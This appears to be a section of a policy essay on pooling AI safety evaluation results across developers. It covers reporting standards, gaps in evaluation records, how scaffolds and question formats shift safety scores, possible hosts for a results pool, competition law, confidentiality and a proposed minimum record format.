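McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They cited Merck's handling of its rofecoxib data as an example to avoid. Developers following the standard report, among other things, the exact model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty of the result and how human experts performed. The standard measures how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test with a full description can score highly.

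Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those reports came out before the standard existed and were among the most detailed of their time. For its best-documented test, each report at least partly met this many of the criteria that applied:

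| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better taken together, as 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one of them. None of the three met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

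The three companies also left out different details when they reported versions of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A pooled analysis would need both from every company.

Two larger projects cover more than biology. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results and a public repository that anyone can add to. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, what settings they used, the results and, optionally, the model's answer to each question. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

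The results arrived in 31 different formats, many with important fields missing. These are the average shares of records that included each item, with every format given equal weight:

| Item | Records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service or platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how random the answers are) | 23% |
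| Maximum length of answer | 23% |

The number of samples matters most for pooling. Without it, an analyst cannot tell whether a 1% failure rate means 1 failure in 100 samples or 100 in 10,000, and so cannot weight the result properly.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that checks such records and shows readers what is missing. They applied it to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside group supplied 16.6% of those settings on average, and the developer supplied none.

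Independent checks were also rare, with 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs having results from only one party. Reuel's team examined 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size. Outside groups report results more often for safety benchmarks than for benchmarks of general ability.

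### When the test changes the answer

An early language model, LLaMA 65B, has two published scores on the same general-knowledge benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner and colleagues explain that the testers used different software to run the benchmark. Because the software can change a score this much, an analyst who pools results by benchmark name may be combining different tests.

Small changes to a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on the virology test that all three companies used. It had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

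In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) directly measured how test conditions affect safety scores. He ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both on their own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it. The main study, whose plan he registered in advance, included 60,112 scored answers.

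In a smaller experiment, he changed the format of the questions but kept their content the same. Open-ended questions produced safer scores than multiple-choice ones, by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap does not mean the models themselves became safer. But it is large enough to hide many real differences between models.

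Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, map-reduce, lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). It broke each question into parts and usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model working on the parts received an open-ended question.

The effect of map-reduce varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. These changes average to a 1-point rise, which describes neither model. Comparing the models has a similar problem, because using the scaffold shifts the gap between these two by 35.6 points. Analysts can pool results safely only if the testers used the same conditions or if the analysts treat each condition separately.

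Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of his testing software. He published the code and asked an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model. The map-reduce result held when he left Opus 4.6 out.

Faulty tests can also produce false zeros. Batzner's team reran some published evaluations and found that the official records for the Pythia family of models on one reasoning benchmark contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The models did answer when the team ran them, though they scored poorly. In a safety test, an empty answer could easily count as safe behaviour. Singh and Loke raised a similar objection to the zeros in the rosiglitazone trials.

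### Who could hold the pool

The FDA could pool antidepressant trials from eight companies because those companies needed its approval to sell their drugs. The closest equivalent to the FDA for AI is a government institute that tests models. It has no product to sell, it can handle classified or hazardous material, and some developers already share details of their tests with such institutes. But an institute without legal powers gets only what developers choose to give it, and often only briefly. Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

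European rules are somewhat firmer. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code does not define "appropriate", so Charnock's team proposed three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and at the highest they have full access and can retrain the model. The lowest level is enough to count failures, and to compare the model with and without safeguards if the developer lets evaluators switch them off.

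The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has a sharing agreement. Its members may be more willing to share confidential information with it than with a government. The weakness of an industry body is that its members decide what to submit and what to publish. GSK, for example, publicly disputed the 2007 rosiglitazone result even though its own pooled analysis had found a similar one.

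Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits to finish. None of the published commitments requires the auditors to use the same tests or combine their results, so their reports could be as hard to compare as the developers' own.

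Auditors and a government institute could divide the work. The auditors would check each developer's records on site and certify the counts, and the institute would combine them. Neither would have to rely on the developer's own summary, and the institute would not need a copy of every transcript. The auditors' contracts would have to allow them to give the institute the counts.

### Competition law

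Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead lists the exchange of commercially sensitive information among the legal risks of joint safety work. Sharing results for an unreleased model could reveal to rivals what is coming and when, though failure counts for a model already on sale reveal little about prices or plans. Developers could reduce the risk by submitting results only after release, or by sending them to an independent body that keeps each company's data from the others.

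Most of the recent argument has been about a request much broader than pooling evaluation results. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) collected the views of a group of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance how it views a particular plan.

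A pool of test results would fit that procedure well, because the companies could describe exactly what they would share and with whom. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing legal routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Routine failure counts may not qualify, depending on how the bill defines threat information. Competition law therefore seems to be a reason to design the pool carefully and ask for a letter first, but only a weak reason not to create the pool.

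### Secrets, hazards and missing tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some testing private. An evaluator with deep access could work out details of a model's design or learn how to get past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They recommend precautions used in other industries, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and logs of who opened which file.

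A pool can also work with less information. Developers could run an agreed program on their own computers and send in only the two numbers that the Peto method needs for each comparison, the observed minus expected failures and the variance of that difference. The prompts and transcripts would never leave the company. But nobody could reclassify the failures later, as the Columbia University reviewers did with suicidal events. An auditor would need to read a random sample of transcripts to check the counts.

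Biological and chemical test questions may also be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer omit such details from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body. Readers must trust the body's judgement, but they know that somebody outside the company has seen the material.

Selective reporting is harder to fix. For the model that fails once in 500 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 14% chance of finding no failures. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the result with the fewest failures, the chance of reporting none rises to 35%. This can happen without dishonesty, because teams often rerun a test after changing the prompts or fixing the software, and may believe that the last version is the best.

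Drug regulators deal with this by asking sponsors to plan their analysis in advance, and AI developers could register each test before running it. Hardly anyone does so for AI benchmarks. In Reuel and colleagues' records, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Developers could also follow GSK's 2004 settlement with New York, which combined compulsory posting of results with random checks against the raw data.

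### The minimum record

A pool of AI safety tests would need at least the following from each developer:

| Part of the record | Contents | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Date of registration, definition of a failure, planned number of runs, and the outcome of every registered test, including abandoned ones | To see which results are missing |
| Model | Exact version, the model it derives from, and which safeguards were on | To avoid counting one model family several times |
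| Test | Version, question format, scaffold and tools, and a code for each prompt | To pool only results from the same conditions |
| Settings | Temperature, answer limit, platform, and who ran the test | To let someone else repeat it |
| Grading | Who or what judged the answers, and how often a second grader agreed | To estimate how many failures the graders missed or invented |
| Counts | Runs, failures, refusals and empty or invalid answers for each prompt | To weight the result and allow for repeated prompts |
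| Comparison | The same counts for the previous model, the model without its safeguard, or a common control model | To separate a risky model from a hard test |

The Every Eval Ever format already has a place for much of this, and a developer could supply the comparison as a second record. But the format accepts records with many gaps because it is meant to collect whatever evaluators have published. In a safety pool, analysts should instead exclude results with missing counts or conditions from the main estimate and report how many they excluded and from which companies, so that a developer cannot improve its standing by withholding details.

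Reporting counts for each prompt requires little data, since a test of 1,000 prompts on two models fills only 2,000 rows. Analysts could use the prompt codes to see when two developers had used the same prompt, and neither developer would have to publish it. The record does not include model weights, training data or transcripts.
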